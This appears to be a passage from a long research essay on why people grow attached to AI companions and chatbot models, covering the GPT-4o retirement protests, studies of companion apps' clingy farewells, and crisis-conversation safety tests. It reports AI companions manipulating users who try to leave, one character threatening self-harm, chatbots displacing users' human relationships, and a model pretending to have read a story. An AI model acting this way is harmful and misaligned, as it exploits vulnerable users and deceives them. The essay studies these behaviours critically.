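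In another experiment, with 302 users, even an imagined improvement caused some mourning. When the update only made the companion better at understanding language, the mourning score was 21.4, compared with 13.9 for no change, and the identity discontinuity score was 45.7, compared with 18.4. Mourning rose to 40.0 when the more capable companion was also in love with over 600 other users. People may therefore grieve a little for an old model even if the new one is better in every respect they care about.

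Ru (2026) proposes in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that people decide whether a changed companion is the same one by considering its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour, and their shared history, and that they give these different weights. The theory concerns robots and has not yet been tested, but it fits the Replika episode. The figure on the screen stayed, but its behaviour changed, and many users concluded that their companion was gone. De Freitas and colleagues likewise found that people thought a companion's identity changed more when it became cold or lost erotic role-play than when it lost its facial expressions.

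### OpenAI replaces GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as a "legacy option", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes it as the default for paying users. A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found the older models "buried in settings", which fits Lai's account better.

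The reprieve lasted about six months, until the retirement planned for February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* dates the end of access through the API, the connection that lets other software use the model, to the same month. Without it, people could no longer use GPT-4o in other apps either.

The August change came closer than Replika's to replacing only the model. Users kept the same accounts and chat window, and presumably the same stored memories. But OpenAI also took away most users' ability to choose a model, and it may have changed the system prompt at the same time, since companies can write different instructions for different models.

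### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers sorted them by theme. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

Some attached users distinguished sharply between the model and the rest of ChatGPT. One wrote about a companion called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another compared using a new model to meeting a new person. A third regretted not getting to say goodbye.

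Users expressed anger at the company about as often as affection for the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by main theme. Users' experiences with GPT-4o account for 14.9% of the posts, and OpenAI's response and trustworthiness account for 15.3%.

Others thought the new model was worse at its job. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* quotes someone who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of their fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it hadn't. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, includes similar complaints about reasoning, as well as a comment that GPT-4o's removal felt "like losing a companion".

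Many users called GPT-4o's successors cold, robotic or soulless. But researchers who assessed several generations of GPT models by clinical criteria concluded that, in the words of their title, empathy is not what changed. If they are right, users may have missed a familiar style, or a kind of warmth that clinical ratings of empathy don't capture.

### From grief to the model

In these protests, people said that their companion was gone, although almost nothing about ChatGPT had changed except the model. One could argue from this that they were attached to the model, and therefore that the model made them attached. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a related warning from one researcher, that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

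The first of the argument's two steps is the stronger, and it has some support from outside OpenAI. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mock funeral that people in San Francisco held for Claude 3 Sonnet, a general assistant, less than two weeks before GPT-5 came out. Anthropic had shut off access to the model, and mourners said they missed its voice.

ChatGPT also automatically sends some sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to a different model. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints from some users that this interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred for emotional matters. These users objected to the model changing partway through a conversation, even though the window and the earlier messages stayed in place. A better test would switch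 models without telling users, since people who know about a switch may notice differences they would otherwise have missed.

### Lost choice and lack of warning

People also dislike having a choice taken from them, even if they aren't attached to what they chose. Lai tested whether this could account for the protests by searching the posts for language about losing a choice. Posts with such language were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%). They were also somewhat more likely to contain grief or talk of friendship and betrayal (19.3% compared with 13.4%), but this difference could have been due to chance.

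Lai concludes that losing a choice turned private grievances into demands for rights and did not simply amplify people's attachment. This is reasonable, but the sample was small, and the data are also compatible with grief being twice as common in posts about lost choice. Someone who writes one short message about a dead friend may also be just as angry about the missing menu without mentioning it.

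In the experiment with imagined updates, the option to return to the original companion removed almost half of the mourning that the companion's coldness caused. But that option gave people both a choice and the prospect of getting the old companion back. OpenAI also restored both when it brought back GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the relief that followed which of the two people had wanted.

The lack of warning probably made both episodes worse. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that people whose companions disappear through updates, safety measures or shutdowns get no closure, and that no platform has deliberately designed such endings.

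GPT-4o's two removals could help show how much warning matters, because OpenAI announced the second one in advance. But a simple comparison would be misleading, because people still using GPT-4o in February 2026 had kept choosing it over newer models for months and were probably more attached, on average, than those who lost it in August 2025.

The protesters were also a small, self-selected group. Posts from 381 accounts can show that some people felt bereaved, but not how many of ChatGPT's users did. The number could be lower than the protests suggest, or it could be higher, because people ashamed of their attachment may have kept quiet.

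### Grief after changes to other parts

People also grieve when companies change parts other than the model. Do and colleagues compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Chai tested limiting the visible chat history to the last 14 days, and users objected that they needed to revisit and resume old conversations. Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and later removed it for them. When SpicyChat lost its iPhone app, by contrast, people mostly complained about inconvenience, because they could still reach the same companions on the web.

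For 19 of these events, the team analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. The team used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the changes. Several of these effects were larger when the change removed or restricted something that had sustained the relationship, and when the company gave users little help with the transition.

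The study can't show how often updates upset people because, apart from shutdowns and other complete losses of access, it included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction. It is more useful for comparing disruptions. Users grieved after losing chat history at Chai, a feature at Replika and the model at ChatGPT. The cause of attachment could differ between products, but it is at least as likely that people notice whichever part the company takes away.

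Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which users experienced forgotten details, outages and new models as disruptions to a relationship. In the Reddit posts they analysed, knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent grief.

### Moving a companion to another service

Moving a companion's description and memories to a different model might satisfy people who are attached to the character or the shared history, but it should not satisfy those attached to the model itself.

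The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. Around the time of the shutdown, the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of its users. Most experienced the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, but most also tried to save their companion's persona and recreate it on another platform. Scientific American describes a man Banks interviewed, whom it calls Mike, who had created a companion named Anne in the app and hoped that she could come back.

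The #Keep4o posts contain few stories of this kind. Lai attributes the difference to how people understood their companions. Soulmate users who thought of the companion as a persona or a set of data could imagine it existing elsewhere. The #Keep4o protesters tended to think that theirs existed only in GPT-4o on OpenAI's service, so their only option was to demand it back.

Practical circumstances could explain much of this difference. Soulmate had closed for good, so its users had to move their companions or lose them. GPT-4o's users had reason to hope that OpenAI would reverse its decision, and it did within days. People who had already moved to another service also had less reason to post under a hashtag for bringing GPT-4o back.

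An attempt to move a companion doesn't show that the move worked. The most informative comparison would be between users who reached GPT-4o through another app before February 2026 and users who gave a new model the old character description and memories. If the first group felt they still had their companion and the second did not, the model would be essential to their attachment. If both groups felt they did, the character and the history would matter more.

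### What people are attached to and what made them attached

Even if these tests confirmed that many people were attached to GPT-4o itself, they would not show that GPT-4o was unusually likely to make people dependent, which is the second step of the argument.

If a company randomly gave half of its new users model A and half model B, and the two groups scored equally on a dependence scale a year later, the choice of model would have made no difference to how dependent they became. If the company then swapped the two groups' models, both groups might still be distressed, because each had got used to a particular voice. Their distress would show that they were attached to their own model, but not that either model fosters more dependence than the other.

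If the people who lost A were more upset, they might have been more attached to it, or they might have found B unpleasant to talk to. OpenAI's change went only from GPT-4o to a less validating model, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-4o's popularity also affected the size of the reaction to its loss. As ChatGPT's default, it reached an enormous number of people, including many who were already lonely or in distress. If one user in 10,000 becomes strongly attached to whatever model they are given, a model with 100 million users will have 10,000 people grieving its loss, and a model with 100,000 users will have ten. Only the first will have a protest movement, even though users of both models are equally likely to become attached.

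Apart from the protests, there are reasons to suspect that GPT-4o fostered dependence. It was more validating than its successor, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner made people sadder when their conversations ended. The protests add evidence that some users regarded the model, rather than ChatGPT as a whole, as their companion. Only a swap test on new users could show whether GPT-4o made people more dependent than another model would have.

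The Replika episode is weaker evidence about the model, because nobody outside the company knows whether the weights changed. It does suggest that people care more about how a companion behaves than how it looks, but behaviour can come from the weights, the instructions or a filter. The episode also can't show that erotic role-play caused the attachment. Replika sold romantic relationships, which may have deepened people's feelings, but people who wanted one were also more likely to choose Replika and pay for it.

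Users' grief after a company removes a feature is also a poor guide to whether the company should have kept it. If a feature fosters dependence, the people it has affected most will find it hardest to give up. Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats as a safety measure, and some users found the loss very distressing. Their distress is a reason to give notice and support, but it doesn't show whether the chats had helped or harmed them.

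## Tests of finished apps: farewells and conversations in crisis

Researchers can test a chatbot by sending text straight to the model through its API, or by opening the app and typing as a user would. The API gives them control over everything the model reads, and most published tests of models use it. But it leaves out what the company adds to its own app, such as hidden instructions, stored memory and filters.

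### One model through two interfaces

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured how much it matters whether ChatGPT is tested through the API or the website. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one about social bias and one about safety, and put each to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and to the ChatGPT website, which gave logged-out users the same model. They asked every question three times each way, with web search on and off.

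With search off, the website was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the API on the bias questions and 2.6 points less accurate on the safety questions. With search on, it was 3.8 points more accurate on the safety questions. Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the team also checked whether the two interfaces disagreed more than chance would explain. On the safety questions without search, two API answers differed 4.3% of the time, two website answers differed 8.2% of the time, and an API answer differed from a website answer 10.3% of the time. The interface added some disagreement, but much of it also occurred between answers from the same interface.

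The wording differed far more. On a scale where 1 means that two answers use exactly the same words, API answers to the same safety question scored 0.77 against each other, and website answers scored 0.48. API answers compared with website answers scored only 0.16. One reason is that 39% of these API answers contained only the chosen option, while website answers nearly always included an explanation. A comparison of meaning that left out the bare answers still found a clear gap between the two interfaces.

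For dependence, how a chatbot words its answer matters more than which option it chooses. Two chatbots that talk to people quite differently could score almost the same on a test that only checks whether they pick the right answer. The audit can't show how large the difference is in companionship, because it used single questions from anonymous visitors with no stored memory. Earlier work by Kirgis and colleagues, which the team cites, comes closer. They found that in conversations of several turns, two generations of ChatGPT differed between the API and the chat interface in sycophancy and in how much they pushed back.

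Testers also have to decide what information about the user to give the judge of a reply. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading models on a seven-point scale. The judge rated the advice about 5 when it had no information about the user, but about 3 when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Including as many as five facts about the user in the question did not close the gap. Something similar probably applies to emotional replies. Most people can ignore a chatbot's complaint that they are leaving early, but it may harm someone who has been trying for weeks to use the chatbot less.

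### Goodbyes in six companion apps

A goodbye makes a useful test because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps reply to one. A GPT model played the user, holding a casual conversation of four exchanges and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative and which of six tactics it used.

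PolyBuzz's companions replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie's to 57%, Replika's to 31%, Character.AI's to 26.5% and Chai's to 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%, which De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) was much larger than the team had expected. The sixth app, Flourish, is for mental health and wellness, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. The often-quoted 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

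Flourish shows that an app can offer emotional support and still let people go. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as support for their view that an app's purpose, wellness or retention, influences how it behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app and may differ from the others in its model and instructions as well as its purpose. Chai also fits the explanation poorly. The company had been selecting replies and training models for engagement since 2023, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. (The team reached Chai's chatbots through an API, so users of the app may have met different replies.)

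The characters are another possible cause. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random from those on the screen. If jealous boyfriends are popular on PolyBuzz and wizards are popular on Character.AI, the two apps will have different rates even with the same model and company instructions. Testing every app with the same few character descriptions would remove this difference.

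In the audit, every conversation began with a new account or a fresh chat, and the goodbye came after four exchanges. The companions' objections to someone leaving therefore did not depend on months of stored memories.

### The effect of a clingy reply

To test whether such replies keep people talking, the team ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then told them to pick and send a goodbye. Jessie replied with a randomly chosen prewritten line, either a neutral goodbye or an example of one of five tactics taken from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

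The table compares how often the apps used each tactic with how people responded to it in the experiment. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average seconds people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
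| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |
| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. Engagement was up to 14 times as high, according to the abstract. The most effective tactic raised the average number of messages almost 16-fold, though from a very small baseline, and kept people about 80 seconds longer.

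The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people answered politely, and some of them reassured Jessie. Jessie sometimes said she wanted to mention one more thing, and in every such conversation they read, the person showed curiosity, usually by asking what it was. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, enjoyment was about 57 out of 100 whether Jessie tried to keep them talking or just said goodbye. Talking to her for fifteen minutes instead of five made no difference. According to a 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they sense an intent to manipulate them.

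Staying in a conversation after meaning to leave resembles loss of control over use, which is a sign of dependence. The experiment is weak evidence of such loss, because participants said goodbye when the software told them their paid time was over, not because they had decided to leave, and they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. It does show that certain words can delay people's departure. Because the line was scripted, this result holds whether an app's words come from the model's weights, a character description or a company writer.

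The table also gives some reason to doubt that the apps' farewells are deliberate. Complaining that the user is leaving too soon was the apps' most common tactic, but it was one of the two least effective at keeping people. Hinting at something more to come worked best, yet the apps did this in only 16% of their manipulative replies. If a company had picked farewells by testing which ones made people write back, the most effective tactics should be the most common. The model may instead have produced many of these replies by imitating what a clingy friend or lover would say in a story. But the experiment tried only one wording of each tactic, and different wordings might have changed the ranking.

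Companies have little reason to drop the tactic that best prolongs conversations, hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 when the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, and 70 when it said it needed the user. When it hinted at one more thing to say, the average was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye.

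### People who tried to leave

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, from September 2026, describes goodbyes after real relationships, based on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats.

One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in several years later to look up old chats for the study, the companion said it had missed her. Another woman wanted to end a relationship with a Character.AI character that had become possessive and criticised her clothes. The character begged her to stay and threatened to harm itself. She knew it was not a person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

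These accounts involve different parts of the product. A user created the possessive character and based it on a mentally ill figure in a book, so its description may well have led the model to write the threat. A man who wanted to leave Kindroid, another companion app, went back because the companions waved and moved their mouths when they talked, which is a feature of the interface. Another man's companion, which ran on ChatGPT, a general assistant, would tell him on his way to school that it wanted to hear that evening how his day had gone.

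A product can prompt users to look after it without a language model. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares AI companions with the Tamagotchi, a toy pet from the 1990s that also prompted people to respond to its needs. The toy needed only a few lines of ordinary software to do this. Unlike the toy, a language model can also fit its appeal to what the user has just said.

The researchers conclude that companies design these systems to hold on tightly to their users. The interviews support the claim that some companions behave this way, but they are weaker evidence that companies designed them to. Users can't see why a companion said something, and a threat from one user-made character is little evidence of what Character.AI intended. The researchers also recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, so people who left without difficulty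 are probably underrepresented.

### Eight chatbots and a user in crisis

People in distress may turn to a chatbot when they most need other people. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, published in October 2026, introduces MIRROR-Eval, a test of how chatbots respond in this situation. A language model played six people in suicidal crisis, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68, each at an earlier stage and at a later, more dangerous one. It talked to the chatbots through the interfaces the public uses. Each conversation had 20 turns, and the researchers kept ten conversations for every combination of person, stage and chatbot, for a total of 960.

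The study tested eight configurations. Three were Character.AI characters (Bully Cheerleader, Best Friend and Therapist) running on PipQueak 2, the app's default model at the time. The others were Replika and four general chatbots in their ordinary mode. Another language model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and seven kinds of protective behaviour.

One of the harmful kinds, which the researchers call "human connection displacement", comes close to fostering dependence. It covers replies that present the chatbot as better than human relationships or as the only relationship the user needs, and replies that belittle the people who support the user. The table gives the average number of flags for this kind of reply per conversation over both stages, calculated from the published figures.

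| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags of any kind | Flags for displacing human connection, per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 2.4 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 2.7 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 4.5 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.5 |

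Companion apps did much worse overall but only slightly worse on displacement. The four companion configurations averaged 2.3 displacement flags per conversation, compared with 2.1 for the four general chatbots, and Replika had fewer than Gemini or GPT-5.5. About three quarters of GPT-5.5's harmful flags were for displacement, so a chatbot can handle a crisis fairly safely in other respects and still present itself too much as the one to talk to.

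General chatbots and companion apps still differ on the protective flags. General chatbots encouraged the user to turn to friends, family or others about 3.6 times per conversation at the earlier stage and 5.5 times at the later one. Companion apps did so less than once per conversation at either stage. GPT-5.5 may therefore tell a user in the same conversation that it is always there and that they should call their sister. A count of only the harmful flags would leave out the second message.

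Grok 4.3 had the most displacement flags, though it is a general chatbot and the researchers gave it no character to play. It was also among the worst overall, and at the later stage all 60 of its conversations had five or more harmful flags. It often detected that the user was in danger, so failure to detect danger was not the main problem. A chatbot evidently doesn't need to be sold as a companion to behave this way. The researchers say the test cannot show, for any of the eight configurations, whether the behaviour comes from the model's weights or from the app's instructions.

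### Three characters on one model

The Character.AI results come closest to a test that changes only one part of the product, because the character changed while the app and the default model stayed the same. At the earlier stage, the average number of flags per conversation was as follows:

| Behaviour | Bully Cheerleader | Best Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming the user | 4.60 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
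| Agreeing with hopeless beliefs | 1.35 | 1.93 | 3.62 |
| Displacing human connection | 2.32 | 2.42 | 2.38 |

As expected, the bully did much more shaming than the other two characters. The Therapist agreed with hopeless beliefs almost three times as often as the bully did. But all three characters displaced human connection almost equally often. At the later stage, they differed a little more on this measure, from 2.35 flags for the Therapist to 3.02 for the bully.

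If a behaviour stays the same while the character changes from a bully to a therapist, its source is probably something the characters share. That could be PipQueak 2's weights, instructions that Character.AI adds to every chat, or the simulated user, who was isolated and may have drawn such replies from any character. It could also be that all three descriptions present a character who relates to the user personally. Testing a fourth character with no interest in the user, such as a bored librarian, would help separate these explanations. The researchers picked three contrasting characters out of tens of millions, so the result may not hold for others.

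The scoring may also be inaccurate. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags and largely approved them, but they did not check whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly to the transcripts. In one published example, it flagged a reply in which Grok offered to listen at any hour of the night. The definition seems to require a claim to be better than a friend, which the reply did not make. If GPT-5.4 counted mere offers to be available, the totals for displacement may be too high, and chatbots that often make such offers would look the worst.

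In one conversation, a Character.AI content filter interrupted only at the eighteenth turn, and the chat then went on much as before. An API test would have missed this because the filter is a safety feature outside the model.

### Ten models in the same kind of role

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from October, instead tested ten models as companions without the apps. For each of 1,300 invented users, GPT-4o wrote a suitable character, such as a friend or partner with a particular temperament, and all ten models played the same characters. Each model received only the character's description, the conversation so far and a standard prompt to reply. There was no app memory, and there were no notifications.

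The test covers 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation, control and disregard for the user. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, played the user and was told to push the companion toward one kind of harm. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had committed it, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 3.8% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%, averaged over conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Models from one company could differ almost as much, since GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, behaved unsafely in 36.5%. Because the descriptions were the same for every model, most of this variation must come from the models. An app company that replaced Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.6 Luna and kept its characters would probably see far fewer harmful replies, at least to users who push for them.

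The average unsafe rate for the ten models also rose with the length of the conversation, from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. Part of this increase is expected, since a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail and one failure is enough to make the conversation count as unsafe. Among the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so at the first reply, and 44% did so after the third turn. Grading only the first reply would therefore have missed most of the failures.

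These rates don't show how often ordinary users meet such behaviour, because the simulated user applied pressure on purpose, and the team chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to play the user because it drew out the most failures. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. The 13 kinds of harm don't include dependence. A companion counts as unsafe if it invents an affair or insults the user, but one that encourages dependence by being kind, attentive and available every night may pass.

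MIRROR-Eval and CompanionSafe together can't show whether the model or the character matters more, because they measure different things. CompanionSafe compared models ranging from careful to careless, while MIRROR-Eval tested three characters on a single model that did badly in all of them. With a careful model, the bully character might have done far worse than the friend.

### Finding the source of a behaviour

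An app test includes the effects of instructions and filters that outsiders can't read, but like any comparison of finished products it can't show which part is responsible. Take the difference between one of Character.AI's characters and ChatGPT. Let *F*(*m*, *p*) be the number of harmful flags for model *m* in product *p*, with *C* for Character.AI and *G* for ChatGPT. Then

*F*(*m*_C, *p*_C) − *F*(*m*_G, *p*_G) = [*F*(*m*_C, *p*_G) − *F*(*m*_G, *p*_G)] + [*F*(*m*_C, *p*_C) − *F*(*m*_C, *p*_G)]

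The first bracket is the effect of changing the model inside ChatGPT, and the second is the effect of then moving Character.AI's model from ChatGPT into its own app. Both brackets contain *F*(*m*_C, *p*_G), the result for Character.AI's model running in ChatGPT. MIRROR-Eval could not measure this result because users cannot run one company's model in another company's app.

A model test such as CompanionSafe makes comparisons of this kind, but in a product that the researchers invented. It would miss a companion that acts needier as its store of memories grows, and the notifications that bring the user back to it. Researchers could test for these effects by repeating the same conversations while adding the parts of a real app one at a time.

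| Test | What it would show | Who has to give access |
|---|---|---|
| The app as sold | Whether users meet the behaviour | Nobody, if testers can open accounts |
| The app's model alone | Whether the model behaves this way without the app's instructions | The model's developer |
| The model with the app's instructions and characters | What the instructions add | The app company, and for some characters their authors |
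| The same, with months of stored memories | What memory adds | The app company, and users if the memories are real |
| The app with another model inside | Whether the behaviour remains when the model changes | The app company and the other model's developer |
| The live app, with one part varied at random for months | Whether the behaviour makes people dependent | The app company and the users who take part |

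Outside researchers could start by repeating the 120 MIRROR-Eval conversations with Grok 4.3 through xAI's paid API, without the app's instructions. If the displacement flags stayed near 4.5 per conversation, the likely source would be the model's weights, but if they fell to Claude Sonnet 5's level, it would be something in the Grok app. The researchers would need to run each conversation several times, since Encarnación and colleagues found that identical questions get different answers. xAI would also have to confirm that the app and the API were running the same version.

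Testing Character.AI depends more on the company. It controls the app, the default model and the instructions that go with every chat, so it could run almost the whole series of tests itself. An independent tester would need the company to run PipQueak 2 without those instructions and another model with them. For the farewells, a few hundred goodbyes to the same ten characters, using two models with the app's instructions on and off, would be enough to show whether the clinginess comes from the model, the instructions or the character.

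All of this would still show only where a behaviour comes from, not whether it makes users dependent. The users in MIRROR-Eval, CompanionSafe and the audit of farewells were all programs, and the people who talked to Jessie did so only once. The interviews cover relationships of up to two years, but they rely on memory and selected excerpts and have no comparison group. To learn whether clingy goodbyes make people dependent, an app company would have to switch them off for a random half of its new users and measure dependence in both halves some months later. De Freitas and colleagues could write Jessie's lines themselves, but they would have needed Replika's help to run that experiment on its app.

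## Whether an effect can be divided among parts that work together

A company could add the parts of its app one at a time, as the tests above require, and still not get a single figure for what each part contributes. If a warm manner and a memory of the user deepen dependence mostly in combination, the contribution of each depends on which one the company adds first. Researchers and lawyers who work on AI have argued more broadly about whether safety can be a property of a model at all.

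### The dispute about models and safety

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone, because harm depends on context. For example, a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords, only asks someone to click on a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link. The model has no access to that page, and an attacker can withhold any other telling detail. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails in general. They conclude that most defences should be outside the model, as email scanners are.

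Their exceptions include material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also limit the argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they leave out overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they accept that "studying models makes sense".

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He accepts several of their points but maintains that changing the model is sometimes a sensible way to make AI safer, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He argues that finding the best place for a measure takes careful judgment, and that blanket statements ruling out either the model or its surroundings don't help.

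These positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether anyone can judge a model safe without knowing how it is used, while O'Keefe asks where to intervene. A harm could depend on every part of a product and still be easiest to reduce by retraining the model. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on models useless, so the remaining dispute is over how often the model is the right place to intervene.

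Some of the confusion is also about the word "model". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI models could not scheme against its developers. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also included long-term memory, tools and guardrails. A claim that "the model" does not foster dependence would mean very different things on those two readings.

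### How far the argument carries over to dependence

The premise about context holds for dependence. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants agreed that the same action can be a nuisance in one setting and a catastrophe in another. One of the report's examples is a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. Similarly, a chatbot's promise to be there at any hour matters more to someone who has stopped seeing friends.

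The premise that the model lacks information is only partly true. A phisher hides his purpose from the model, but a lonely user often states the problem outright, and the software can supply much of what the user leaves out. Character.AI's published template already put a timestamp in the prompt, and a company could also add how many hours the user had chatted that week. The prompt would still lack information about the user's other apps and about friends the user never mentions. But much of the missing information is missing because of how the company designed the prompt, which it can change.

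Caution would also do less damage here. Refusing to write any emails would ruin a useful tool, whereas toning down a chatbot's declarations of need would take little away from most people. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. Some replies may even belong with Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions. A companion chatbot's threat to harm itself if the user leaves is wrong in almost any setting other than a story the user clearly wants.

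Engineers often hold a stricter view than Narayanan and Kapoor. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software products, argues that neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe by itself, because harm arises only when it acts on the world or when people act on its results. On this view, examining a model can never be enough to guarantee safety, though it may still be useful. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which applies system safety engineering to AI, recommends measuring individual components as well as whole systems, so that someone can step in when a component drifts out of its acceptable range.

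### An invented example

Suppose a company randomly assigns new users to four versions of a chatbot and measures their dependence after six months. All the numbers here are invented.

| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain manner | 10 | 11 |
| Warm manner | 14 | 23 |

The version with both features scores 13 points higher than the plain chatbot. If the company adds warmth first, the score rises from 10 to 14 and then to 23, so warmth seems to account for 4 points and memory for 9. If it adds memory first, the score rises from 10 to 11 and then to 23, so memory accounts for 1 point and warmth for 12. Both calculations are correct and use the same four scores.

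The reason they disagree is the joint effect. Added separately, warmth contributes 4 points and memory 1, which makes 5. The remaining 8 points appear only when a user has both:

23 − 14 − 11 + 10 = 8

Whichever feature comes second gets all 8.

One way to settle the matter is to average over the possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley:

warm manner: (4 + 12) / 2 = 8
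memory: (1 + 9) / 2 = 5

These shares add up to 13 and don't depend on the order in which the features are counted. With two features, the method gives each one half of the joint effect, or 4 points. An equal split is a fair rule, but the experiment does not show that half of the joint effect comes from memory.

The averages also fail to predict how changing the product would affect the score. Removing the warm manner from the full version would lower the score by 12 points, and removing memory would lower it by 9, but their Shapley values are only 8 and 5. A manager who relied on those values would underestimate both remedies. If she instead added the two true effects, she would expect a fall of 21 points, but removing both would lower the score by at most 13.

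### Shares that hold only for the conditions studied

Geneticists faced this problem when they asked how much of a trait, such as height or a test score, comes from genes and how much from the environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) argued that this question has no answer for an individual when the causes interact. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot tell who did more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

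Lewontin noted that we can still ask which of two alternative causes produced a result, even when we can't divide a result among causes that work together. When Replika's companions became cold toward users, someone at the company knew whether it had changed the weights, the instructions or a filter. But we can't say what percentage of a user's attachment came from the weights, just as we can't say what percentage of a wall came from the person who mixed the mortar when someone else laid the bricks.

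Statisticians usually respond by dividing up the differences between people instead. Analysis of variance, the standard method, estimates how much of the variation in a group is associated with each factor. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on who is in the group. For example, a gene with a large effect explains none of the variation in a population where everyone carries it.

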